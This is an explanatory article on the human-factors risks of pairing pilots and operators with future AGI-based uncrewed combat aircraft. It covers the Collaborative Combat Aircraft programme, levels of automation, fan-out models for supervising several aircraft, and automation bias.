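# Identifying the risks of human-AI teams in future AGI-based uncrewed combat aircraft

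## Uncrewed combat aircraft, their operators and what AGI would add

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a military aircraft that has no one on board and can carry weapons. The older term is "unmanned combat aerial vehicle", or UCAV. People still plan its missions, give it orders, monitor it, load its weapons and answer for the results. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design that work. In studies published in 2022 and 2024, human factors researchers asked what could go wrong between those people and an aircraft run by artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. No such aircraft exists, but the researchers wanted to find the risks early, while design changes are still cheap.

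### Who decides what

Uncrewed combat aircraft differ mostly in how they split decisions between people and software. In a remotely piloted aircraft, people make nearly all of them. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper carries missiles and bombs, and a pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground station, usually over a satellite link. An autopilot can hold its course and height, but the crew choose where it goes, where its cameras point and when it fires.

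A collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, flies with crewed fighters and takes tasks from their pilots. A fighter pilot is already flying one aircraft and cannot steer a second by hand, so software has to make more of the decisions. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that in early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a crewed US stealth fighter, gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to a single CCA, a YFQ-44A. The CCA's autonomy software then carried out the manoeuvres and the simulated combat tasks.

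Weapons are a harder case. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement General Dale White, who manages major weapon programmes, said such tests validate that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the pilot gives permission and the software performs the steps that follow, but they don't specify how much may happen between the human decision and the launch. Approving one shot at one target a second beforehand is a very different decision from approving shots at any hostile aircraft in a block of sky for the next ten minutes. Anyone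 assessing the risks has to find out which kind of approval the designers intend.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report against fully autonomous weapons, helped to spread the shorthand that writers on military autonomy use for human control. With a person "in the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets only on that person's command. With a person "on the loop", the machine can select and attack targets by itself while the person watches and can override it. With a person "out of the loop", the machine acts without human input. These terms describe single decisions better than whole aircraft. According to the Air Force, a person stays in the loop for a CCA's weapon release. For manoeuvring, the same person is on the loop at most, and if two aircraft in close formation drift towards each other, the software may have to react before any pilot could notice.

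An AGI-based aircraft could take over work that a CCA leaves to the pilot or to planners on the ground. Its software might infer what a commander would want when the plan has failed, choose between competing tasks, assign work to other aircraft, or give reasons in plain language for a different plan. Designers could still reserve weapon release for a person, because AGI is a level of ability and does not determine who holds authority. That person would have the same formal authority as with a CCA but could have much less influence over the outcome, because they would be approving a proposal from a system that had gathered and weighed the evidence and framed the choice.

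### Combat aircraft programmes in December 2026

The best-documented programme is American. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). A Y prefix, as in YFQ-44A, marks a test aircraft. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anduril finished the first Fury from its Ohio factory on July 27, after 126 days, on a line with a planned capacity of up to 150 aircraft a year. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force took delivery of a new FQ-42 in September at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Units there had already been using test aircraft to work out weapons loading, maintenance and operating procedures.

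The Air Force keeps the exact price of its CCAs secret. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the Air Force official Timothy Helfrich puts it at roughly less than $30 million an aircraft, a third or less of the cost of an F-35 fighter. In June the goal was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it had grown to at least 500 by 2032, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, and the Air Force also wanted another 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9. It eventually intends to field about 1,000 CCAs. None is in operational service yet, and Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, expects the first around the end of the decade.

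Flight tests have moved from stand-ins to real CCAs, and from one aircraft to several:

| Date | Test |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot controls an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA |
| Summer 2026 | Both CCA designs fly beside crewed fighters, which do not control them |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fires a missile at a digital target |
| Early October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A |
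| 26 October 2026 | Several CCAs fly in formation under Shield AI's software |

The October 2026 "first" was the first time an F-22 pilot had directed an actual CCA in the air. An F-22 pilot had already directed an MQ-20 standing in for a CCA, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* describes. The date of the formation flight, given in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026), relies on the word of Shield AI, whose Hivemind software flew the aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) adds that the aircraft practised tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range, meaning too far away to see. In early December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the General Atomics design had also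 launched a missile. All of these tests check whether the aircraft and the software work. How many aircraft one pilot can usefully direct remains unsettled, and a senior Air Force general warned in December that pilots could be overwhelmed by data.

The Air Force buys the "mission autonomy", the software that flies the aircraft and carries out tasks, separately from the airframe. Six companies hold contracts, three of them have funding for a first six-month round of competition, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027. Every supplier has to follow a government-owned standard, so that any company's software can run on any of the aircraft. In February 2026 Anduril and Shield AI announced that a YFQ-44A had switched in mid-flight from one company's software to the other's (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s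 Lattice AIs*, 2026). An aircraft that looks the same to a pilot and has the same name may therefore not behave as it did last month, and a risk assessment of "the FQ-44" may be out of date after a software update.

Other countries also have programmes, including Britain's Brontanax. Australia has the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there and which flew with an American F-15EX fighter during a Pacific exercise in the summer of 2026, according to The Aviationist's *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (2026). Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet from the drone maker Baykar, first flew in December 2022 and hit a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile in November 2025. China showed several large uncrewed combat aircraft at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Observers can learn little from a parade about what the software can do or which decisions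 Chinese operators would make themselves, so most public knowledge of the human side of these aircraft comes from the American programme.

### Supervisor, teammate or tool

A pilot who sets a task and oversees the software that flies it is exercising supervisory control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who developed the idea at MIT, divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, stepping in when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. For the F-22 pilot, teaching meant issuing the directives, and monitoring meant keeping track of an aircraft that might be many kilometres away while also flying the F-22. Supervisory control takes less manual work than flying, but the supervisor has to notice problems without making the control movements that would have revealed them.

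A human-AI team is a group of people and AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal, each making some decisions. The idea overlaps with supervisory control but emphasizes what the person and the machine need from each other. For example, a CCA flying ahead of a fighter may supply the pilot's only view of an approaching enemy, while the CCA needs the pilot's permission to fire at it. A delay by either may endanger both.

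Researchers disagree about whether to call the machine in a human-machine pair a teammate. One argument for the word is that joint work depends on coordination. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), argued that people who work closely together must be able to predict one another, redirect one another and tell when a partner is in difficulty, and that joint work fails when automation cannot support this. On this view, research on human teams already describes the problems designers face, and a designer who thinks of the machine only as a tool will focus on its controls and miss failures of coordination. The argument rests on what the work demands and does not assume that the machine has loyalty or feelings. Klein and colleagues were sceptical about how far machines could meet those demands.

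Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has made the opposing case for years, most fully in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He holds that people and computers are different kinds of thing, and that modeling a computer on a human colleague produces systems that are harder to control and too easy to trust. He wants designers to build powerful tools instead and keep people in charge of them. For combat aircraft, the best reason to do this is responsibility. A human wingman who fires on the wrong aircraft can explain the decision and face a court martial, but software can't do either in any meaningful sense. If everyone around the software speaks of a teammate's mistake, the people who wrote it, bought it and authorized it to fire may find it easier to avoid responsibility.

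The two positions are less opposed than the argument about words suggests. Klein's side better describes what to examine, because a pilot and a CCA have to anticipate each other whatever the CCA is called, while Shneiderman's side is right about who answers for the outcome. An assessor can use the methods of team research to study how the pilot and CCA depend on each other and still assign every responsibility to a person or an organisation. AGI would make the dispute harder to resolve, because a system that could talk, propose plans and explain itself fluently would seem like a colleague whether or not anyone approved of the metaphor, and pilots under pressure would probably treat it as one.

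### How close AGI is, and what flies the aircraft now

When human factors researchers wrote the 2022 and 2024 studies, people commonly treated AGI as a distant prospect. As of December 2026, it looks much closer. A single general-purpose AI model can write software, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and work alone through computer tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether such a model already counts as AGI depends on which tasks the definition requires. The label matters less for risk assessment than it used to, because some abilities once associated with AGI, such as planning across unfamiliar problems and conversing fluently about them, are now commercially available.

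Flight autonomy software differs from a general AI model. It repeatedly turns sensor readings and a pilot's directive into headings, speeds and positions, fast enough to keep an aircraft in the air and on a computer small enough to fit inside it. Engineers write some parts as explicit rules and can train others by trial and error in simulators. A general model learns from vast collections of text, images and code, and the largest ones run in data centres and may take seconds or minutes to answer. Progress in one does not automatically carry over to the other. A model's ability to prove theorems is poor evidence that it could keep an aircraft in formation while an enemy jams its radios. Good formation flying is also no evidence that the software could do anything else, and the same caution applies to results from VENOM, a programme in which the US Air Force tests autonomy software in modified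 F-16 fighters.

One aircraft could combine a general model with specialised software. The most obvious arrangement is layered: the general model would interpret orders, plan and communicate with the pilot, and the specialised software would fly the plan. This is a guess about future design, but it would create a new boundary inside the aircraft, between planning and flying. The planning layer might be wrong about what the flying layer can do, and the pilot, who receives information only from the planning layer, might have no way of noticing.

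### Hazards, risks and the system around the aircraft

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Suppose a pilot permits a CCA to fire at any hostile aircraft in a block of airspace, and a friendly aircraft, damaged and unable to identify itself, then enters that airspace. The hazard is an armed aircraft with a permission that no longer fits the situation. Risk combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, much as the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines it. For an aircraft that does not exist, severity is far easier to judge than likelihood. Shooting down a friendly crew would clearly be a catastrophe, but there is no record of past flights from which to estimate how often it would happen.

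A risk control is a technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent a risk or limit its harm. In this example, the software could let the permission lapse after a minute. Air controllers could be required to cancel permissions before they send anyone through the area. A government could require a separate permission for each target and forbid those that cover a whole area. All three seem sensible, but each adds work. If permissions lapse after a minute, the pilot has to keep renewing them in the middle of a fight, and after nine renewals may make the tenth without looking.

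That is the main reason why human factors specialists assess the aircraft only as part of a sociotechnical system, which means the people, machines, organisations and rules whose interaction produces the outcome. The idea goes back to 1951, when Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London described how a mechanised method of cutting coal had broken up the small, self-reliant groups in which British miners used to work. The machinery worked as promised, but absence and strain rose among the miners, and the mines gained less from the method than they expected. The problem was a poor fit between the equipment and the organisation of the work, which inspecting the equipment alone would not have revealed.

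The American programme already has many such joints. One company builds the airframe and another may supply the software. What the Air Force pays for that software depends partly on operator feedback and combat performance, which gives suppliers good reason to please pilots, who may well prefer an aircraft that interrupts them less. Trevithick notes that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to pass control of a drone between services during a mission. During a handover, permission to fire that the first operator gave might still be in force without the second operator knowing, even if the airframe, the software and both operators were all working properly.

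## Working out who does what as autonomy grows

Human factors specialists map roles to catch gaps, such as a permission to fire that remains in force after a handover. They divide the mission into steps and record what each person does at each step, what they need to know, and what they can no longer see because a machine now does the work. This last item is the easiest to leave out, because operators rarely ask for information they don't know exists.

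The map of who does what has to cover more people than the pilot. In 2025 researchers on Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS*, a German project on control interfaces for uncrewed military vehicles, defined a common set of roles that includes a mission commander, an air vehicle operator, a payload operator, an intelligence analyst and a safety director. A fighter pilot who directs CCAs takes on parts of nearly all these jobs, and software takes on other parts. An assessor should look hardest for tasks assigned to neither a person nor software.

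### One mission, four arrangements

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher in a valley 300 kilometres away. A remote pilot could fly it from a ground station. If the aircraft can fly itself, someone on the ground could supervise it. A fighter pilot might instead task four CCAs from the cockpit. Or a commander might state only the intent, such as that no launcher in the valley may threaten the transport aircraft due at dawn, and leave software to turn this into tasks for as many aircraft as needed.

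Command by intent is still partly speculative for combat aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent AI system for engineering and operations, cites a 2019 report by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that military uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator each. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. The design aim in *GURU* is to move people from continuous piloting to setting intent and limits, handling exceptions and authorising actions. In the example mission, the work might change like this:

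| Step | Remote pilot | Supervisor of one aircraft | Fighter pilot with four CCAs | Commander who states intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Takes off | Checks the plan and releases the aircraft | Takes control of aircraft already in the air | Sets the goal, limits and deadline |
| Transit | Steers and manages fuel | Monitors the route and answers alerts | Assigns positions around the fighter | Follows overall progress |
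| Search | Directs the camera with a sensor operator | Chooses the area | Divides the valley among the aircraft | Ranks priorities |
| Identification | Studies the image | Confirms or rejects the software's label | Checks a proposed target between other tasks | Sets the standard of proof in advance |
| Decision to engage | Decides and fires | Approves a shot | Approves one shot or several | Sets the rules and rules on exceptions |
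| Return | Lands | Monitors the landing | Hands the aircraft back | Reads a report |

Before launch, all four people need to know what the aircraft carries, how much fuel it has and which version of the software it runs. The remote pilot checks these against a list with the ground crew. The supervisor also needs to know the assumptions behind the flight plan, such as clear weather over the valley, but cannot see the routes that the planning software rejected. The fighter pilot receives aircraft that someone else loaded and launched, and has to remember which of the four aircraft carries which weapon. The commander needs to understand what the force can do but may not know which aircraft will go, because the software hasn't chosen them yet.

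In transit, the remote pilot has to know the weather, the airspace and the delay on the satellite link, and already lacks the vibration and noise that would warn a pilot on board. The supervisor can miss ice on a wing because the autopilot corrects for it and keeps the aircraft level, hiding the drift that a person at the controls would have had to fight. The fighter pilot needs to know where each CCA is and what it will do if its radio link fails, but can't watch any of them for long. The commander can see that the mission is on schedule but may not see how much fuel a detour has used.

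During the search, people can mistake a badly searched area for an empty one. A remote pilot who directs the camera knows roughly where it has pointed. A supervisor sees a map of the ground covered, which may not show that cloud spoiled a third of the pictures. If the CCAs send the fighter pilot only the contacts that their software scores as promising, the pilot cannot see the contacts that scored below the threshold and has to know what that threshold is. A commander who reads "no launchers found" also needs to know how good the search was, which the message doesn't include.

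The remote pilot and sensor operator identify the launcher by comparing the image with what they know of launchers, decoys and local lorries, and can often keep looking until they are satisfied. The supervisor receives the image already labelled and has to know how often such labels are wrong. The fighter pilot may see a small picture on a tablet, from an unfamiliar angle, in the middle of another task. The commander sets the standard of proof beforehand, such as agreement between two kinds of sensor, and does not see when a lorry meets that standard by accident.

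*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) lists three things people need to keep meaningful control over the decision to engage: a working understanding of the targeting system, enough understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice of target. The remote pilot has the best chance of having all three. The supervisor can scrutinise a target if the display shows the evidence as well as the label. The fighter pilot may understand the system and the situation well but not have ten seconds to scrutinise the target. A commander who approved a class of targets hours earlier cannot scrutinise any particular one unless the software refers it back as an exception, so whoever wrote the test for exceptions has decided which of these attacks a person will review.

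On the flight home, permissions to fire have to end, and the fighter pilot has to know which CCAs still carry weapons before handing them over. Afterwards, people have to learn from what happened. The remote pilot remembers the whole flight, the supervisor has a log of alerts, and the fighter pilot saw only parts of what each CCA did. The commander gets a summary compiled by the same software that ran the mission, so the summary is a poor basis for judging that software.

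In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (2026), Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center expect that managing drones will become a main part of a fighter pilot's job and that flying will matter less. In their concept, software gathers information and proposes plans, while the pilot defines objectives, sets priorities, monitors progress and makes the decisions that call for human judgement. The pilot has the more senior duties, but nearly all of them depend on information that the software has selected.

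### Levels and stages of automation

The oldest tool for describing such a split is the scale of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank set out for remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the version most people now quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program selects the event for reporting at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

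If the pilot is too busy to answer, the software cannot fire a weapon at level 5 but can at level 6. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built a simulator with a mode like level 6, in which software armed and fired the weapons of four uncrewed aircraft unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Engineers call this management by exception.

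A single level of automation cannot describe a system that searches by itself but waits for permission to shoot. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages, each of which can have a different level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They advised designers to choose each level by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

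A CCA might have highly automated sensing, analysis and firing, but require human approval at the decision stage. An assessor who rates the automation of all four stages can see that a mistake in analysis will reach the pilot as a reasonable-looking proposal. Assigning a single automation level based on the decision stage would hide this.

### What people and aircraft need from each other

The sharpest critics of levels object that they treat autonomy as a quantity to move between human and machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, focus on interdependence instead. For example, two CCAs might both wait for approval before firing. One shows the pilot a fresh image, the time the launcher last moved and the positions of nearby friendly troops. The other shows only the word "launcher" and "91%". Both are at level 5 for the decision, but only the first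 gives the pilot much basis for refusing.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned the objection into a method called interdependence analysis. The analyst breaks a task into parts and lists who could perform each part and who could support them. For every pairing, the analyst asks what each party has to be able to see of the other and of the task (observability), what each has to be able to anticipate (predictability), and how each can influence what the other does (directability). Dependence is unavoidable when one party cannot do the job alone, and optional when help would only make the result faster or more reliable. Designers easily overlook optional dependence because the system runs without it.

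This table covers one part of the mission, deciding whether a contact in the valley is the launcher. The CCA's software performs the task and the fighter pilot supports it.

| | What the pilot needs from the CCA | What the CCA needs from the pilot | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The image, its age and the evidence for the label | A sign that the pilot has seen the request; friendly positions the pilot knows of | The pilot approves an attack on the strength of an old picture |
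| Predict | Warning of the next request, and what the aircraft will do if no answer comes | An estimate of how long an answer will take | The CCA turns away just as the pilot approves |
| Direct | A way to order a second look or withdraw permission | A way to interrupt when the launcher starts to move | The pilot has doubts but can only accept or refuse |

Each cell can become a testable requirement, such as that every image must show its age. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for finding requirements the analysis missed. They sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 6 categories and 21 subcategories, ranging from sharing information to handling failures. They also examined how the requirements differ when a human leads, when a robot leads and when the two share the lead. When they tried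 the scheme on 448 further requirements, 412 fitted. Because the other 36 did not, the checklist is better used after the analysis than in place of it.

Defenders of levels have reasonable arguments. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, argued in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that how much a machine does affects the people who supervise it, so designers have to choose that amount deliberately. A systematic review, *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications*, found that the level of autonomy directly affects what operators need, including trust and an understandable system, while the other characteristics it examined matter indirectly. Levels are also quick to consult. A military lawyer who wants to know whether the aircraft can fire while the pilot says nothing can get the answer from one number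 instead of searching an interdependence table with sixty cells.

Assessors do best to use autonomy levels and interdependence analysis for different jobs. Assigning a separate level to each stage is a good way to record who has authority. Interdependence analysis reveals more risks because it shows whether the person with authority has the means to use it.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

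A role map that works for one CCA may not work for four. Fan-out is the number of aircraft that one operator can supervise at once, and Olsen and Wood gave an early equation for it in *Fan-out* (2004). The usual form uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

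Imagine that an operator has just finished with one aircraft. Until the neglect time runs out, the operator is free to help others, and each of them takes one interaction time. The number of others is therefore the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the original aircraft gives the total:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each aircraft can operate unaided for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the operator can attend to four others before returning to the first, so the fan-out is 5.

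Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that aircraft also wait. Two may need help at the same moment, so that one has to queue, or the operator may not notice that an aircraft needs help at all. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the sum becomes 120 ÷ 60 + 1, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

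Trevithick reports proposals for three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and that it isn't clear what ratio the US Air Force now expects. With the same interaction and waiting times, each CCA would have to operate on its own for two minutes at a time in a group of three, and for seven minutes in a group of eight. In seven minutes, an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 90 kilometres. Operating alone for that long may be easy on the way to the valley but quite unrealistic under fire, so a single ratio for a whole mission doesn't mean much.

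The formula also overestimates how many aircraft one operator can control in other ways. With five aircraft in the example, the operator is busy for all 150 seconds of every 150-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would reduce the ideal figure from 5 aircraft to 3, even before accounting for waiting time. The formula also assumes that the aircraft are identical and work independently, and that the operator has no other tasks, but a fighter pilot must also fly their own aircraft. Because the formula uses averages, it doesn't account for an enemy attacking all the CCAs at once, so that they all need help at the same time. This is the worst case for a queue, and an enemy would probably choose to attack this way.

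Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences to measure the waiting. Three people used each of four displays: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations for easing busy periods, and a timeline with automatic firing and the 30-second veto. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, occurred because the operator hadn't realised that an aircraft needed help. Queues accounted for little of it. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by 36% to 67%, and the reduction was still 36% with automatic firing.

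The operators who received recommendations struggled most in the harder session. They kept trying to perfect the schedule in their free moments and lost track of the aircraft. A display that recommends ranks higher on the scale of automation than one that only informs, but a designer could not have predicted these difficulties from the scale. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that operators often failed to notice a problem.

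The waiting times also came from people controlling four aircraft, and there is no reason to expect the same waits with eight. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, finds a more basic problem, which is that neglect time, as researchers usually measure it, mixes how long a robot can cope alone with how the operator chooses to divide attention. Perkins's model separates the two, and across three experiments it predicted the measured fan-out significantly better than older models, which overestimated it. Commanding robots as a group let one person handle more of them, but observe and direct each one less well. A pilot who sends "the northern pair" to search the valley saves time but may not notice that one of the aircraft has stopped searching.

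With AGI, the formula would give absurd results. If an aircraft could look after itself for an hour and each interaction took 30 seconds, the fan-out would be 121. Neglect time ends when performance drops, but an aircraft sends a request to fire when it is performing well and has found a possible target. As long as a person must approve each attack, these requests limit how many aircraft one person can supervise, and better software may increase the number of requests by finding more targets.

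### What happens when operators try it

There is little direct evidence about crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Rehder, Cardoso Junior and Villani (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Human Factors and AI Influencing Operator Performance*, found 212 papers in one database and ranked them by relevance. By publication, they had read 26 of the at least 41 papers they meant to read. Fifteen of the 26 reported experiments, with 32 participants on average, although seven papers did not say how many people took part. Four of the experiments simulated ground stations and only two simulated flight. The review's counts also conflict, with seven papers on mental workload in the text but four in the tables. The review gives a fair idea of what researchers have studied, but it is not a sound basis for setting a safe number of aircraft.

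A supervisor needs at least to know where the aircraft are. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) used an eye tracker to time how quickly five military helicopter pilots, tasking up to seven drones in a simulator, found a named drone on the map. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven. These data don't really support the paper's conclusion that pilots could keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected. None of the differences was statistically significant, and because the drones arrived gradually, the pilots had also had more practice by the time they had seven. The spread of search times did grow, with some searches taking much longer than others.

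Judging a machine's proposals is harder than locating the machine on a map. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) had 40 military aircrew fly a fifteen-minute low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit displayed a drone's proposal, which consisted of a picture with a target and a landmark and a statement about where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had ten seconds to say whether the statement was true. Half the statements were true, and at first the aircrew were wrong about half the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

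Eighteen of the aircrew then spent 45 minutes practising on an ordinary computer. A day later their error rate had fallen from 48% to 25%, while the rate for the 22 who had not practised had fallen from 51% to 43%. A short course helps with this kind of judgement, which makes it a useful option for risk control. But the trained crews still misjudged one proposal in four, even though they saw only one at a time and were not under fire. The practice used the same puzzle as the test, and the participants were about 24 years old on average, so experienced pilots judging real sensor images might do better or worse. Both groups reported a similar drop in workload, so asking them how hard the work felt would not have shown who was making fewer mistakes.

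*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used a task closer to the CCA mission. CAE, the simulation and training company where Scielzo and Lin work, paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with little or no flying experience directed four CCAs from a tablet in an F-16 simulator. In each of four missions, they sorted five radar contacts into real targets and decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each contact, and the experimenters made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the data from each CCA.

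Participants identified contacts more accurately in the missions with mostly good scores, and followed the recommendations more often. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.8 in those missions and 2.4 in the missions with mostly bad scores. Participants noticed poor advice but were still sometimes misled by it, even though they had the data to check it. Trust depended heavily on how a mission began, and changed little when accuracy later changed. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which pilots in combat often won't, so the experiment probably overstates how well pilots would adjust. The extra task meant to raise workload, avoiding hostile boats, had no consistent effect, and the researchers suspect it was too easy.

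Pilots tend to ask for less to do. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) plans for a mission with two fighters, each responsible for four drones, alongside a helicopter, a swarm run from the ground and an overall commander. Each of them would have a separate AI planning system, and the systems would exchange requests and limits. When German Air Force pilots reviewed a mock-up of the cockpit display in a workshop, they wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible. They also wanted to give broad instructions, such as keeping half the drones within a set distance, and thought the display showed too much detail about risk.

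Ernst and colleagues show what the pilot would see if a missile system suddenly appeared during a strike with eight drones on an airfield. The software puts two new plans next to the current one, with bars showing expected mission success, how well each plan meets the objectives and how much risk it carries. Coloured icons mark the problems, and the pilot can open further details or adapt a plan. This is a sensible way to save time, but the pilot will find it hard to tell whether an 80% risk rating rests on good information, and cannot compare either plan with one the software never generated. The workshop measured what pilots liked, and the researchers still intend to test the display in a flight simulator. Until they do, nobody knows whether pilots would spot a bad plan on it.

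Limited cockpit space makes this worse. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a simulator study, a commander uses three 70-inch displays and a 55-inch tabletop screen to oversee three drones through three computer-simulated operators. CCA developers have mostly worked with tablets. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that a 14-inch tablet cannot show large amounts of live data and that the volume could overload the operator. They suggest a brain-computer interface as one remedy, but relying on one seems questionable for aircraft due in service around 2030.

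Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation and training conference on December 1, 2026 that mental load was already overwhelming operators, and that once everything was connected "we risk drowning people in the data". This was a judgement, not a measurement, but his office buys the aircraft and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a difficulty with them. He wants pilots to face a fairly simple set of decisions, and compared the goal to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

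A phone can hide its workings because a person who taps the wrong icon can usually go back, but a pilot usually can't take back a missile, which weakens the comparison. Simplifying the display shortens each interaction, which raises the fan-out, but it may also remove the evidence a pilot would need to reject a bad proposal. Cropsey also wants the Air Force to make its errors in simulation before it risks lives. Experimenters could measure this trade-off in a simulator by mixing wrong proposals in with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones pilots caught with three, five and eight aircraft.

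## How people fail when they supervise automation

The main reason to have a person supervise a CCA is that someone can step in when the software goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this person is often poorly prepared to do so. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work is mostly difficult, such as resolving conflicting instrument readings and handling faults nobody foresaw. The operator also no longer does the easy work, which used to provide practice and keep them aware of what the machine was doing. When the automation fails, the operator has to diagnose and solve the problem with rusty skills, often in a hurry.

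Bainbridge also argued that people have difficulty checking a machine's decisions. Companies install automation because it decides faster than their staff or uses more information, and a person who can't follow the calculation can judge only whether the answer looks plausible. She pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. Since operators get less practice when automation rarely needs help, the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. A pilot supervising an AGI-based aircraft would be an extreme case, because they would take over only when the AGI couldn't solve a problem.

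### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Checking takes effort, which seems wasted when the advice is usually right.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured two kinds of error among students in a simple flight simulation. When the computer aid did not report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that reliable instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

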